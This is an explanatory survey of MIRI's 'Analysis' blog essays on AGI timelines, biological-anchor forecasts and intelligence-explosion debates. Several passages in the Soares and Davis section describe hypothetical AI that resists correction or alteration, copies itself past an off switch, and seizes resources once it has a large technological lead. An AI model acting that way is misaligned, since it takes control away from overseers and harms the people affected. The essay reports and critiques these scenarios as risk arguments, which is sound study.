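# The MIRI blog's Analysis essays on AI timelines, intelligence explosion, security mindset and strategy

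## The blog category, its authors and their basic argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that says it aims to help prevent human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2013 it has filed some of its blog posts under "Analysis". In these posts, its staff asked how soon machines would match human thinkers, what would follow, and what anybody could usefully do beforehand. They disagreed with each other and changed their minds over the years, so the author and date of each post matter.

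A few terms recur in these essays. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. In 2013 the authors often wrote "human-level AI" instead. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* uses a stricter definition, under which the AI must be able to outdo humanity as a whole in science, economics, war and anything else of strategic importance. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. MIRI's early writers called that goal "Friendly AI", and the term "alignment" came into use more than a decade after they took up the problem.

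### MIRI and its main essayists

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its original goal, by MIRI's own account, was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky believed at the time that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He gave up that belief within about three years, and the institute turned to the risk that smarter-than-human AI would not be moral. The Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the name change to 30 January 2013. By then the institute had sold its annual conference and spun off its courses in rational thinking, leaving research as its only activity.

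Luke Muehlhauser joined as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. He wrote most of the early Analysis posts. Nate Soares succeeded him as executive director in June 2015, and by 2016 Muehlhauser was studying AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the blog under both directors. In September 2025 he and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

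### What the category contains

By November 2026 MIRI had filed at least 96 posts under Analysis. Muehlhauser wrote most of the early ones. In *2013 in review: strategic and expository research* (2014) he listed 23 analysis posts for the year, fifteen of them his own and six by Yudkowsky. Many were short surveys of what other people had already said. MIRI's posts from that year include one on the leading AI textbook's treatment of Friendly AI and another on the jurist Richard Posner's view of AI dangers. Two posts with "initial findings" in their titles cover Muehlhauser's research into how well policy-makers would handle AGI and to what extent people can plan for events decades away.

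Short posts took between 5 and 25 hours to produce, and long ones between 10 and 60. The most popular, "When Will AI Be Created?", drew about 15,500 page views. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the posts had settled little. He thought it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of research to find evidence that would even double the odds on one important strategic question.

From 2015 the posts read more like advocacy, with MIRI explaining itself to donors and answering critics. One of these critics was the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, who mocked this line of thought in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. MIRI also posted a lecture Yudkowsky gave at Stanford in 2016 on why alignment is hard.

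The essays become more pessimistic after 2020. In the autumn of 2021 Yudkowsky argued at length by text chat with Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and other AI risk researchers, and MIRI published the transcripts. His "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" followed in 2022. In March 2023 he argued in a *TIME* article, which MIRI reposted, that a six-month pause in AI development was too little and that governments should shut the work down.

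Most of the posts of 2025 and 2026 concern government policy. One explains how states could track AI chips to check that their rivals were honouring an agreement. Two others summarise research papers for general readers, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). One of those papers compares four ways of governing AI and concludes that only a global halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The other is a draft treaty for such a halt. A later post by Aaron Scher appeared with the formal endorsement of MIRI's leaders, which is unusual because most authors on the blog speak for themselves.

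"Analysis" is a loose label, though. MIRI also applied it to *Embedded Agency*, a technical series about agents that are part of the world they reason about, and to a notice that it was giving away 1,000 copies of the 2025 book. MIRI put many of the documents reviewing its own plans under a separate heading, "MIRI Strategy", including its 2013 self-reviews, its mid-2014 plan, its 2017 update and its 2024 announcement of a new course. At least one item, a chat transcript from September 2021, appears under both headings.

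### Soares's four claims and Davis's objections

Despite this variety, most of the authors took the same argument for granted. Soares wrote it out during a fundraiser in July 2015, in *Four Background Claims*, and explained that these were the premises he had in mind whenever he called MIRI's mission important.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had already criticized much the same reasoning in its best-known form, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) praised Bostrom's opening chapters but found serious flaws in the rest. MIRI replied in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, which called his review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's core assumptions. The exchange came before Soares's essay but touches on each of his premises.

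Soares starts from the claim that humans have a very general ability to solve problems and reach goals in all sorts of domains, which he calls intelligence without formally defining it. The opposing view, versions of which he attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, is that the mind is a collection of special-purpose modules. If so, computers will keep improving at chess or driving but never become general, because there is no generality to acquire. Soares finds this implausible because people readily master fields that were foreign to their ancestors. He also argues that whatever separates people from chimpanzees appeared within a few million years, so engineers may need fairly few more insights.

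Davis accepted that humans are versatile, but objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a quantity with a single value and writes differential equations for its growth. He expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but argued that the conclusion that AI will pass quickly from human to superhuman level depends heavily on it. MIRI replied that the equations were only illustrations and offered the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument, which doesn't use them. In that version, people can plausibly build systems that program better than people do, and those systems can build even better programmers. Because programming ability goes along with other reasoning abilities, these should grow too.

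This removes the single scale, but the argument now depends on "goes along with" as it depended on the scale before. If programming skill improved rapidly while skill at, say, persuasion or strategy did not improve, the result would be a superb programmer and not much else. MIRI listed this among the questions on which Bostrom's case depends, so Davis had at least found a weak point.

Next, Soares claims that AI could become much more intelligent than any human. Some people doubt this because they think brains do something no computer can. Soares replies that brains are physical systems, and that his claim is only about problem-solving, not consciousness. Others think humans are already near the peak of intelligence. He replies that this would be as surprising as finding that no aeroplane could outfly a bird.

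The remaining doubters say that the algorithms behind intelligence are so complicated that people will need many centuries to work them out. Soares again appeals to evolution, arguing that the genus *Homo* split off only 2.8 million years ago, so the building blocks must already have been present in chimpanzees. This doesn't show that people can build chimpanzee-level intelligence. Soares saw this problem and used the cleverness of dolphins to trace the building blocks back to the mouse-sized ancestor that dolphins and people share. He then relied on the pace of AI research to argue that mouse-level intelligence looked achievable. That was a reasonable bet. By June 2026, MIRI was pointing its readers to an OpenAI model that had solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

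Davis doubted that a human-level machine would become superintelligent just by being made bigger and faster. He wrote that running faster only saves time, because a slow machine can do whatever a fast one can if its owner is willing to wait. MIRI thought the time saved was what mattered, since scientists who thought a million times faster than humans would do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 2,700 years' worth in a day.

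The figure of a million comes from Bostrom, who compared components. Light travels more than a million times faster than nerve signals, for instance, and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. These comparisons don't measure how fast a working AI would think, and Soares spoke only of running a simulated brain at thousands of times normal speed. Experiments also take time, and MIRI conceded in a footnote that a discovery that needs a giant particle accelerator has to wait until someone builds one. Even so, a thousandfold advantage would be enormous, and Davis's remark gives no reason to expect less.

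Soares then claims that highly intelligent AI systems would shape the future, as humans have shaped it through tools and cities. He considers the objection that no machine could out-compete humanity as a whole, so machines would have to join the economy and trade like everyone else. Soares agrees that they would trade at first. For example, an AI built to collect stamps would start by earning money to buy them. But a selfish actor trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking, and a system with a large enough technological lead could take what it wanted. He calls this the most uncertain of his claims, but still thinks the answer is "a clear 'yes'".

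This is also the point Davis disputed most strongly. Bostrom had noted that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humankind spectacular power. Davis pointed out that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might compare to a person as an elephant does to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no power over it. He also objected to the idea that a machine could outwit eight billion people who did not want to be enslaved.

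MIRI answered that an AI need not be all-powerful, since humans have many limits and still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees. On the elephant, it replied that evolution has difficulty producing the advantages Bostrom had in mind, such as raw speed or the ability to copy and edit one's own software, so their absence among animals is weak evidence about machines. That seems right, but if animal brains are a poor guide to machines, then the human advantage over chimpanzees is a poor guide too, and the claim has to rest on the list of machine advantages alone.

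Davis also suggested building in an off switch that the machine cannot reach, wired to a small grenade if necessary. MIRI replied only that shutdown buttons would need to be combined with solutions to other problems, such as getting an AI to accept correction. A stronger reply would have been that a grenade protects only against an AI that stays on one computer, and Soares would soon list making copies of itself among the things an advanced AI might do.

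The last claim is that such systems will not be beneficial by default. Soares argues that a clever machine would understand what people want but would not necessarily act on it. He is answering the view that humans have grown more peaceful and tolerant as they have grown smarter, and that AI will do the same. Yudkowsky once held a similar view. Soares describes a system in which one part predicts the results of possible actions and another picks the action whose result ranks highest. If the ranking favours futures without cancer, the system will change its own goal only when it predicts that the change would help cure cancer. It might also find that the shortest route to a cure involves kidnapping people for experiments and resisting anyone who tries to alter it.

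Davis thought that teaching a machine ethics, as people now understand it, was one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom feared a master manipulator, but Davis argued that a machine must know what people consider moral to manipulate them well. Once it knows that, he could not see what would be technically difficult about getting it to comply. He proposed choosing some admirable people who are dead, so that the AI cannot tamper with their opinions, and forbidding it to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

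In its reply, MIRI repeated that understanding a motive is different from having it. It then posed a dilemma to Davis, using Gandhi as the admirable person. If programmers install the rule before the AI is intelligent, they must define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code, and they will probably get it wrong. If they wait until the AI can work out the definitions for itself, they need some prior reason to trust its answers. Anyone can see whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, but the AI's progress in ethics would be harder to check because people already disagree about ethics.

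The first half of that dilemma is outdated. It assumes that engineers write an AI's goals by hand, as Soares did when he wrote that computers do exactly what their programmers tell them. Today's systems learn from huge quantities of text, and they pick up a working notion of who Gandhi was and what he would have disliked without anyone defining it, so Davis looks right about understanding. The second half still stands, and the new methods arguably make the problem worse, since MIRI now likens the resulting networks to black boxes whose workings their makers cannot read. In *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), an interview with the research group AI Impacts, Davis still disagreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky about power, off switches and the difficulty of ethics.

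MIRI restated its case in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Soares and Yudkowsky co-wrote. It no longer lists general intelligence as a separate premise, presumably because few readers by then needed persuading. Soares had ended in 2015 by saying that superintelligence would turn out either extremely well or extremely badly, and that it was up to people to decide which. Ten years later, he and his co-authors expected human extinction if anyone built superintelligence with current methods, and they looked to governments more than to researchers to prevent it. They also allowed that it could be only a year or two away, whereas Soares had written of the next century or so.

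## When AGI would arrive

MIRI didn't use a forecasting method to arrive at this shorter estimate. Its best-known essays on timelines (forecasts of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive) mostly argue that nobody has a reliable way to set a date. The essays differ on what people should do about that.

### Muehlhauser's case for uncertainty

Muehlhauser wrote MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* in May 2013, in a week when several journalists had predicted when AI would arrive. Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* expected AIs as smart as humans by 2040, and writers at *Forbes* and *The Economist* roughly agreed. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, summarised Muehlhauser's answer in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book.

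Muehlhauser noted that informed estimates of when human-level AI would arrive ranged from a few decades to a thousand years. He distrusted surveys of experts because he suspected that optimists were more likely to end up in them, and research on prediction suggested that experts do badly at this kind of task. Other people extrapolated trends in computing hardware, but AI also needs software, which looked like the bottleneck. Software progress is hard to extrapolate because it often comes in jumps and is hard to measure. Over several decades, something could also upset any trend: the end of Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip), a shortage of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, or a change in the incentives to build AI. He concluded that one should not be confident that human-level AI would take less than 30 years, or that it would take more than a hundred.

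The figures Grace collected mostly support what he says about surveys. When pollsters asked AI researchers for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 2040. When Robin Hanson asked researchers how far their own subfield had come in twenty years, most said a tenth of the way or less, which implies something like two more centuries. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 published predictions and found that the experts contradicted each other. Their comparison of experts with non-experts is best ignored, because AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced it to a misread spreadsheet column.

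Grace also tested the suspicion about optimists and found a smaller effect than Muehlhauser feared. People working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, but probably by no more than a few decades. An error of that size would make a forecast of 2040 unreliable, but it wouldn't hide the difference between AGI being decades away and a thousand years away.

He did think people could do better by putting numbers on predictions, watching for concrete signposts, pooling many people's forecasts, and breaking a large question into smaller ones. Later that month, MIRI (2013) discussed numerical predictions and pooling again, using a programme at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, as its example.

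Muehlhauser only ruled out being sure in 2013 about when AGI would arrive, so it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong. His 30-year window runs to 2043, but neither AGI in 2030 nor AGI in 2130 would contradict him.

Two years later, Muehlhauser (2015) made a riskier prediction. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, he gave 10 to 120 years as his 70% confidence interval for human-level AI and confidently predicted that it would not arrive within ten years. He defined it as a machine that could match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. He admitted that his ten-year minimum rested partly on a list of what machines still lacked and partly on intuition. He was right. When the ten years ended in October 2025, no machine was close to matching workers in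 95% of the listed occupations, many of which are physical jobs.

Yudkowsky was more willing to name a year. In 2013 he put his median for an intelligence explosion at about 2035, and reported that the researcher Carl Shulman's was about 2080. A median is the year by which a person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Both men had very wide ranges around their medians, but Yudkowsky thought a gap of 45 years between two people who both said "I don't know" was too large to ignore. When a reader asked how he had calculated 2035, he considered deleting the years and keeping only the gap, and called the question of timing "a huge distraction". Both dates are still in the future, and neither came with an argument that anyone could check.

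### The fire alarm essay

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that the same ignorance was a reason to act at once. He opened "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of eight groups of three students, five neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Everyone was trying to look calm while checking whether the others were worried.

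Yudkowsky predicted that there would be plenty of evidence that AGI was coming, but no sign ten, five or two years beforehand that everyone accepted as proof. People who waited for such a sign would wait until it was too late. He compared the missing sign to a fire alarm. He pointed out that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, but people leave when the alarm rings because they know that everyone else has heard it and that nobody will think them foolish.

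Yudkowsky supports his view partly with historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. The details of the first example vary. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives Wright's prediction as a thousand years instead of fifty. The examples are also selective, since fusion power has been "twenty years away" for half a century, as MIRI itself now points out. Neither problem refutes Yudkowsky's claim that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

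He also argued that the most advanced group sets the pace of progress, so a typical researcher's sense of difficulty is poor evidence. Tools also improve, and he estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed five years earlier.

Yudkowsky's best evidence came from a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. One was a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where only common sense tells the reader what a pronoun refers to. Within months, someone had achieved about 70% on the schemas. Yudkowsky concluded that people who can't say what AI will be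 unable to do in two years shouldn't rule things out for ten years.

A forecaster who has no idea which test AI will pass next year may still have good reason to think that AGI needs far more computing power than anyone can buy this decade. Long trends are sometimes easier to predict than single events.

Yudkowsky also cited a survey of 352 AI researchers. Those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a median answer of 44 years, while those asked when every occupation would be fully automated gave 121 years. He thought the gap arose because people were estimating something they can't estimate. The second group had first given dates for several particular occupations, though, and may have pushed the final answer back to stay consistent. Even so, a 77-year difference between answers to such similar questions is a reason to doubt surveys.

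Another, more practical objection is that AI researchers could perhaps agree in advance on what to treat as an alarm, since people obey fire bells partly because schools drill them to. Muehlhauser's signposts were a step towards that. Yudkowsky replied that nobody had made a convincing proposal, and that the next person to try would propose something different.

The reaction to ChatGPT, released in November 2022, is a fair test of these claims. The Metaculus forecasting community's date for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*. Much of the 12-year drop between 2021 and 2022 probably came before ChatGPT. The median forecast in a survey of thousands of AI researchers moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023. Yudkowsky had also imagined the heads of major AI groups still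 mocking such worries at the very end. But by 2024 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected "AGI-like systems" by around 2030, and Yann LeCun of Meta, a noted sceptic, was talking of several years if not a decade.

Some sceptics publicly admitted their mistake. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled telling Yudkowsky in 2009 that human-level AI might take thousands of years. He had considered this radical uncertainty, but later saw that he had demanded proof only from people who expected change. He added that Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen that simply enlarging neural networks would bring progress either. Ernest Davis commented below the post that in 2010, 2016 and even 2019 he had not seen the boom coming.

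So people updated faster and more openly than the essay would suggest, but they still disagreed. For example, superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025, but in spring 2026 the median superforecaster still predicted that AGI would arrive in 2047.

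In 2023 Mark Srednicki, a physicist commenting on Aaronson's post, said that superhuman AI was nowhere near. His benchmark was finding a proof of a known theorem about primes from elementary facts. By June 2026 an OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem, which seems a harder task. A sceptic can still say of mathematics what Yudkowsky said of chess after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, that people mostly learned how easy it was for machines.

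His central claim has therefore held up, though it was fairly safe, since only near-unanimity would have refuted it. He was bolder in suggesting that it might become acceptable to call AGI ten years away only "very soon before the end". That became acceptable by 2024 at the latest, so he will have been wrong on this point if AGI takes until 2050. Some governments have also begun to act without any agreed signal.

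### The dispute over biological anchors

The most thorough attempt to forecast numerically when AGI would arrive came from Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser had gone to work. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, drafted a long report that used quantities from biology to estimate the computing power needed for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

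The blogger Scott Alexander explained the method in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra started with the amount of computation a human brain does and estimated how much computation it would take to train a neural network of similar capacity with current techniques. She reduced this enormous number to account for expected improvements in algorithms, then worked out when somebody would be able to afford the remaining computation. She did this for several anchors, including all the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted the results and arrived at a median of about 2053.

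Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy drew on her report and several others in *Where AI Forecasting Stands Today* (2021). He estimated a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called this approach "the trick that never works". He wrote much of his reply as an imaginary conversation with Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 had estimated the brain's computing power from the retina and extrapolated when computers would match it. Moravec expected a supercomputer with ten trillion operations per second by about 2010. One arrived in 2008, but AGI did not come with it.

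Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at that level of knowledge. Only available computing power follows a regular curve. An engineer who really understood intelligence could build it with less computation than a brain uses, since neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and brains have to compensate by using huge numbers of them in parallel. The amount of computation a brain uses is therefore a poor guide to how much a particular generation of engineers will need.

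Muehlhauser had made much the same complaint in 2015. He put very little weight on brain-based extrapolations, and noted that every adjustment he had seen for the difficulty of software was based on intuition.

Paul Christiano replied that he thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec, who seemed to expect AI's large effects sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. Carl Shulman, whose own median estimate had once been 2080, defended the emphasis on hardware. He argued that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so it made sense to model computing power most carefully.

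Christiano compared the effects of hardware and software on progress in computer chess. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, while hardware had improved by far more than a thousandfold. By that measure, hardware matters more. But no amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to the standard of 2015, so if modern performance is the starting point, software accounts for most of the progress.

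That turned out to be close to the report's main mistake. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with what had happened. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. She expected effective computing power, which counts both hardware and algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7.

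Small differences in the growth rate greatly change how long AI would take to cross the gap, which Alexander describes as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Growth of 3.6 times a year would take about 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year would take less than 12. When the analyst John Crox put the newer figures into a later version of the model, the projected date for AGI was 2030.

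Cotra had relied mainly on one study, which measured how much less computation researchers needed in 2019 to match an image-recognition system from 2012. The amount had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because her target was much broader than recognising images. But even the study's rate works out at about 70% a year, far below what happened. As in the chess example, the study measured progress towards an old and fairly easy standard, and algorithms had improved much faster at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of her model.

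Another weakness, closer to Yudkowsky's complaint, is Cotra's estimate of how much less efficient AI was than the brain. She had to guess, and settled on a factor of roughly 300. In *Open Thread 422* (2026), Alexander passed on a reader's observation that she had based this largely on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contained almost no information about the AI of 2020.

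Alexander gave Yudkowsky a mixed verdict. Yudkowsky had expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and none had come by early 2026. But he had argued that if existing methods wouldn't deliver AGI until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones before then, and Alexander thought this reasoning was basically right.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical. It argues that rough estimates work when each guess is off by a factor of two or so, but that averaging can't fix guesses with no connection to reality. For instance, nematode worms account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor, though they have little to do with how people came to think. The essay also counts test-time compute, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers, as the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander had considered this and judged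 the change too small. Yudkowsky never specified how large a change had to be, so the disagreement can't be settled.

It is too early to call Cotra's date a failure, as both sides do. AGI hasn't arrived, and her 2053 is only three years later than the median date that a panel of experts gave in the spring of 2026. She can fairly be blamed for overconfidence, though. By Alexander's account, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many people in the field now expect. She had fixed important growth rates at single values rather than ranges, which made the result look more certain than it was. To her credit, in 2022 she moved her own estimate to 2040.

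### Forecasts in 2026

The expert figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (June 2026). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the human. The institute asked its panel in which year more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI has arrived, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median answers, given in April and May, were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

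MIRI staff say in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, written after October 2024, that they would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. They give no formula for these estimates, but point to the speed of recent progress, the money and people now in the field, and Yudkowsky's guess that developers need at most two more inventions as important as the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT.

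This forecast rules out AGI arriving after about 2045, so it runs a greater risk of being wrong than the 2013 essay did. It also comes close to the sort of confidence that Muehlhauser warned against, although MIRI had eleven more years of evidence by then.

MIRI and the panel disagree by more than the gap between their dates, because MIRI's dates are for superintelligence and the panel's are for AGI. Opinions vary widely on how much time would separate the two. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gave a 25% chance that it would be less than two years and a 25% chance that it would be more than fifty.

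Forethought's *Broad Timelines* returns to a position similar to Muehlhauser's. It argues that because so many well-informed people still disagree, most readers should spread their expectations over a wide range of years rather than hold short or long timelines. That seems the sounder response to the evidence, provided the range includes the next few years. Muehlhauser's own range ends in 2043, and the panel's medians fall a little later. MIRI's staff would be only slightly less surprised to find superintelligence still missing in 2043 than in 2045.

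## Whether AI would improve itself explosively

How long AGI would take to become superintelligence depends largely on how much AI can contribute to its own development. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on early computers with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

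People who write about AI now call this loop recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky's version of the explosion, nicknamed "foom", is more specific than Good's. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score his and Robin Hanson's predictions, quotes his definition, in which the rise takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades and is local, so one AI ends up far smarter than anything else around. AI could also improve very fast everywhere at once, leaving no single system far ahead.

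### Returns on reinvested thinking

Good's argument shows that a loop of self-improvement could exist, but not that it would speed up, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. The central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is how much more thinking an AI could do if it used its thinking to get better algorithms or more computing power.

Suppose an AI improves by one unit, and the added ability lets it find another 0.9 units. Those lead to 0.81 more, then 0.729, and so on. The total approaches a limit of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten units. If each unit leads to 1.1 units instead, every addition is larger than the one before, and the total passes 1,000 within fifty rounds. The two cases are hard to tell apart early on, since the totals after three rounds are 2.7 and 3.3.

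Yudkowsky borrowed this ratio, which he called *k*, from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same *k* on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So *k* determines whether growth runs away, and the delay between rounds determines how fast. That delay is short for an AI that rewrites its own software and long for one that needs new chip factories.

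The report describes three possible outcomes, one of which is a "fizzle", where *k* is below 1. In many computing problems, exponentially more work brings only a linear gain, so *w* units of work might yield log(*w*). With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3, and adding that gain to the work raises the yield only to about 3.001.

If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", a view Yudkowsky attributed roughly to Hanson. The world economy is full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown at a roughly steady exponential rate for decades. In this scenario, AI would join the economy as a small contributor and gradually speed up its growth.

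For a true explosion, *k* has to be well above 1. Yudkowsky's main evidence is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains didn't become exponentially harder to produce. He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could use its gains that way.

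The evolutionary evidence counts against the fizzle, but it is about how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains. Engineers may run out of improvements earlier or later than natural selection did. Yudkowsky called his summary of the evidence "incredibly oversimplified" and presented the whole subject as an open problem.

*k* also doesn't have to stay constant. An explosion could start and then stop when the easy improvements ran out. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI is by then clever enough to predict the structure of proteins, and it uses the proteins to build molecular factories and faster processors. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without an intelligence explosion. This slightly supports Hanson's view, since he expected specialised tools to do much of the work.

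### AlphaGo Zero and Robin Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been debating foom since 2008. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as expecting the world economy to go through a transition within the next few centuries, after which it may double every few months instead of every fifteen years. But he doubts that one AI project could outrun the rest of the world. He thinks capable AI would need a large stock of knowledge and many specialised parts, which different companies would build and sell to each other.

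In October 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero seemed to challenge this. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had started from records of human games and used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. It ran on four TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and was superhuman after three days of training.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson's position. The program played better without the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. DeepMind had also pulled ahead without a market of component makers to supply it. In two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human ability, even though no AI was improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against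 progress that fast.

Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, while his claim was about abilities as broad as the whole economy. Simple, general tools in computer science had long outperformed people at tasks such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, but most real problems still needed complicated combinations of them. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool, and therefore little evidence about whether simple tools would ever be enough. The complexity of the first really broad AI systems would be better evidence.

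Such systems now exist, and they support Yudkowsky's view on this point. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models, beat many kinds of specialised programs using a simple standard design and a great deal of computing power.

But language models also learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so Hanson was right that AI would depend on accumulated knowledge in a way that AlphaGo Zero did not. He had expected the need for this knowledge to slow AI down, though, and a model needs only months to absorb much of what people have written.

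### Chollet's case against an explosion

Later in 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. He inferred that general intelligence does not exist, and that human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. Yudkowsky replied that "all possible problems" includes worlds of pure noise, where past events don't help predict future ones, and that nobody lives in such a world.

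He used coin flips to explain this. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin except that it has landed heads *M* times and tails *N* times. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next flip as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). The probability is 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails.

A rule that always answers 73% is perfect for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time and terrible for one that lands heads 7% of the time. Laplace's rule can handle both. If the second coin lands heads 14 times in 200 flips, the rule gives 15/202, or about 7.4%. With a fair coin, its estimate soon settles near 50%, and it loses very little. A person is more general still and would notice a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only approach 1/3.

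So some methods are more general than others in any world that has patterns, and the theorem doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. The example doesn't show how much room there is above human generality, but Chollet's argument depends on there being none.

His next premise was that a mind only works in the body, upbringing and culture that it fits. He pointed out that children who grow up without human contact don't develop human intelligence, and that people with extraordinary IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that the children's case proves a mind needs some experience, not that it needs decades of it. He added that all human brains are similar in size, speed and design, so the limits of human geniuses don't show the limits of other minds, just as the cleverest chimpanzees' inability to build rockets doesn't show that humans can't.

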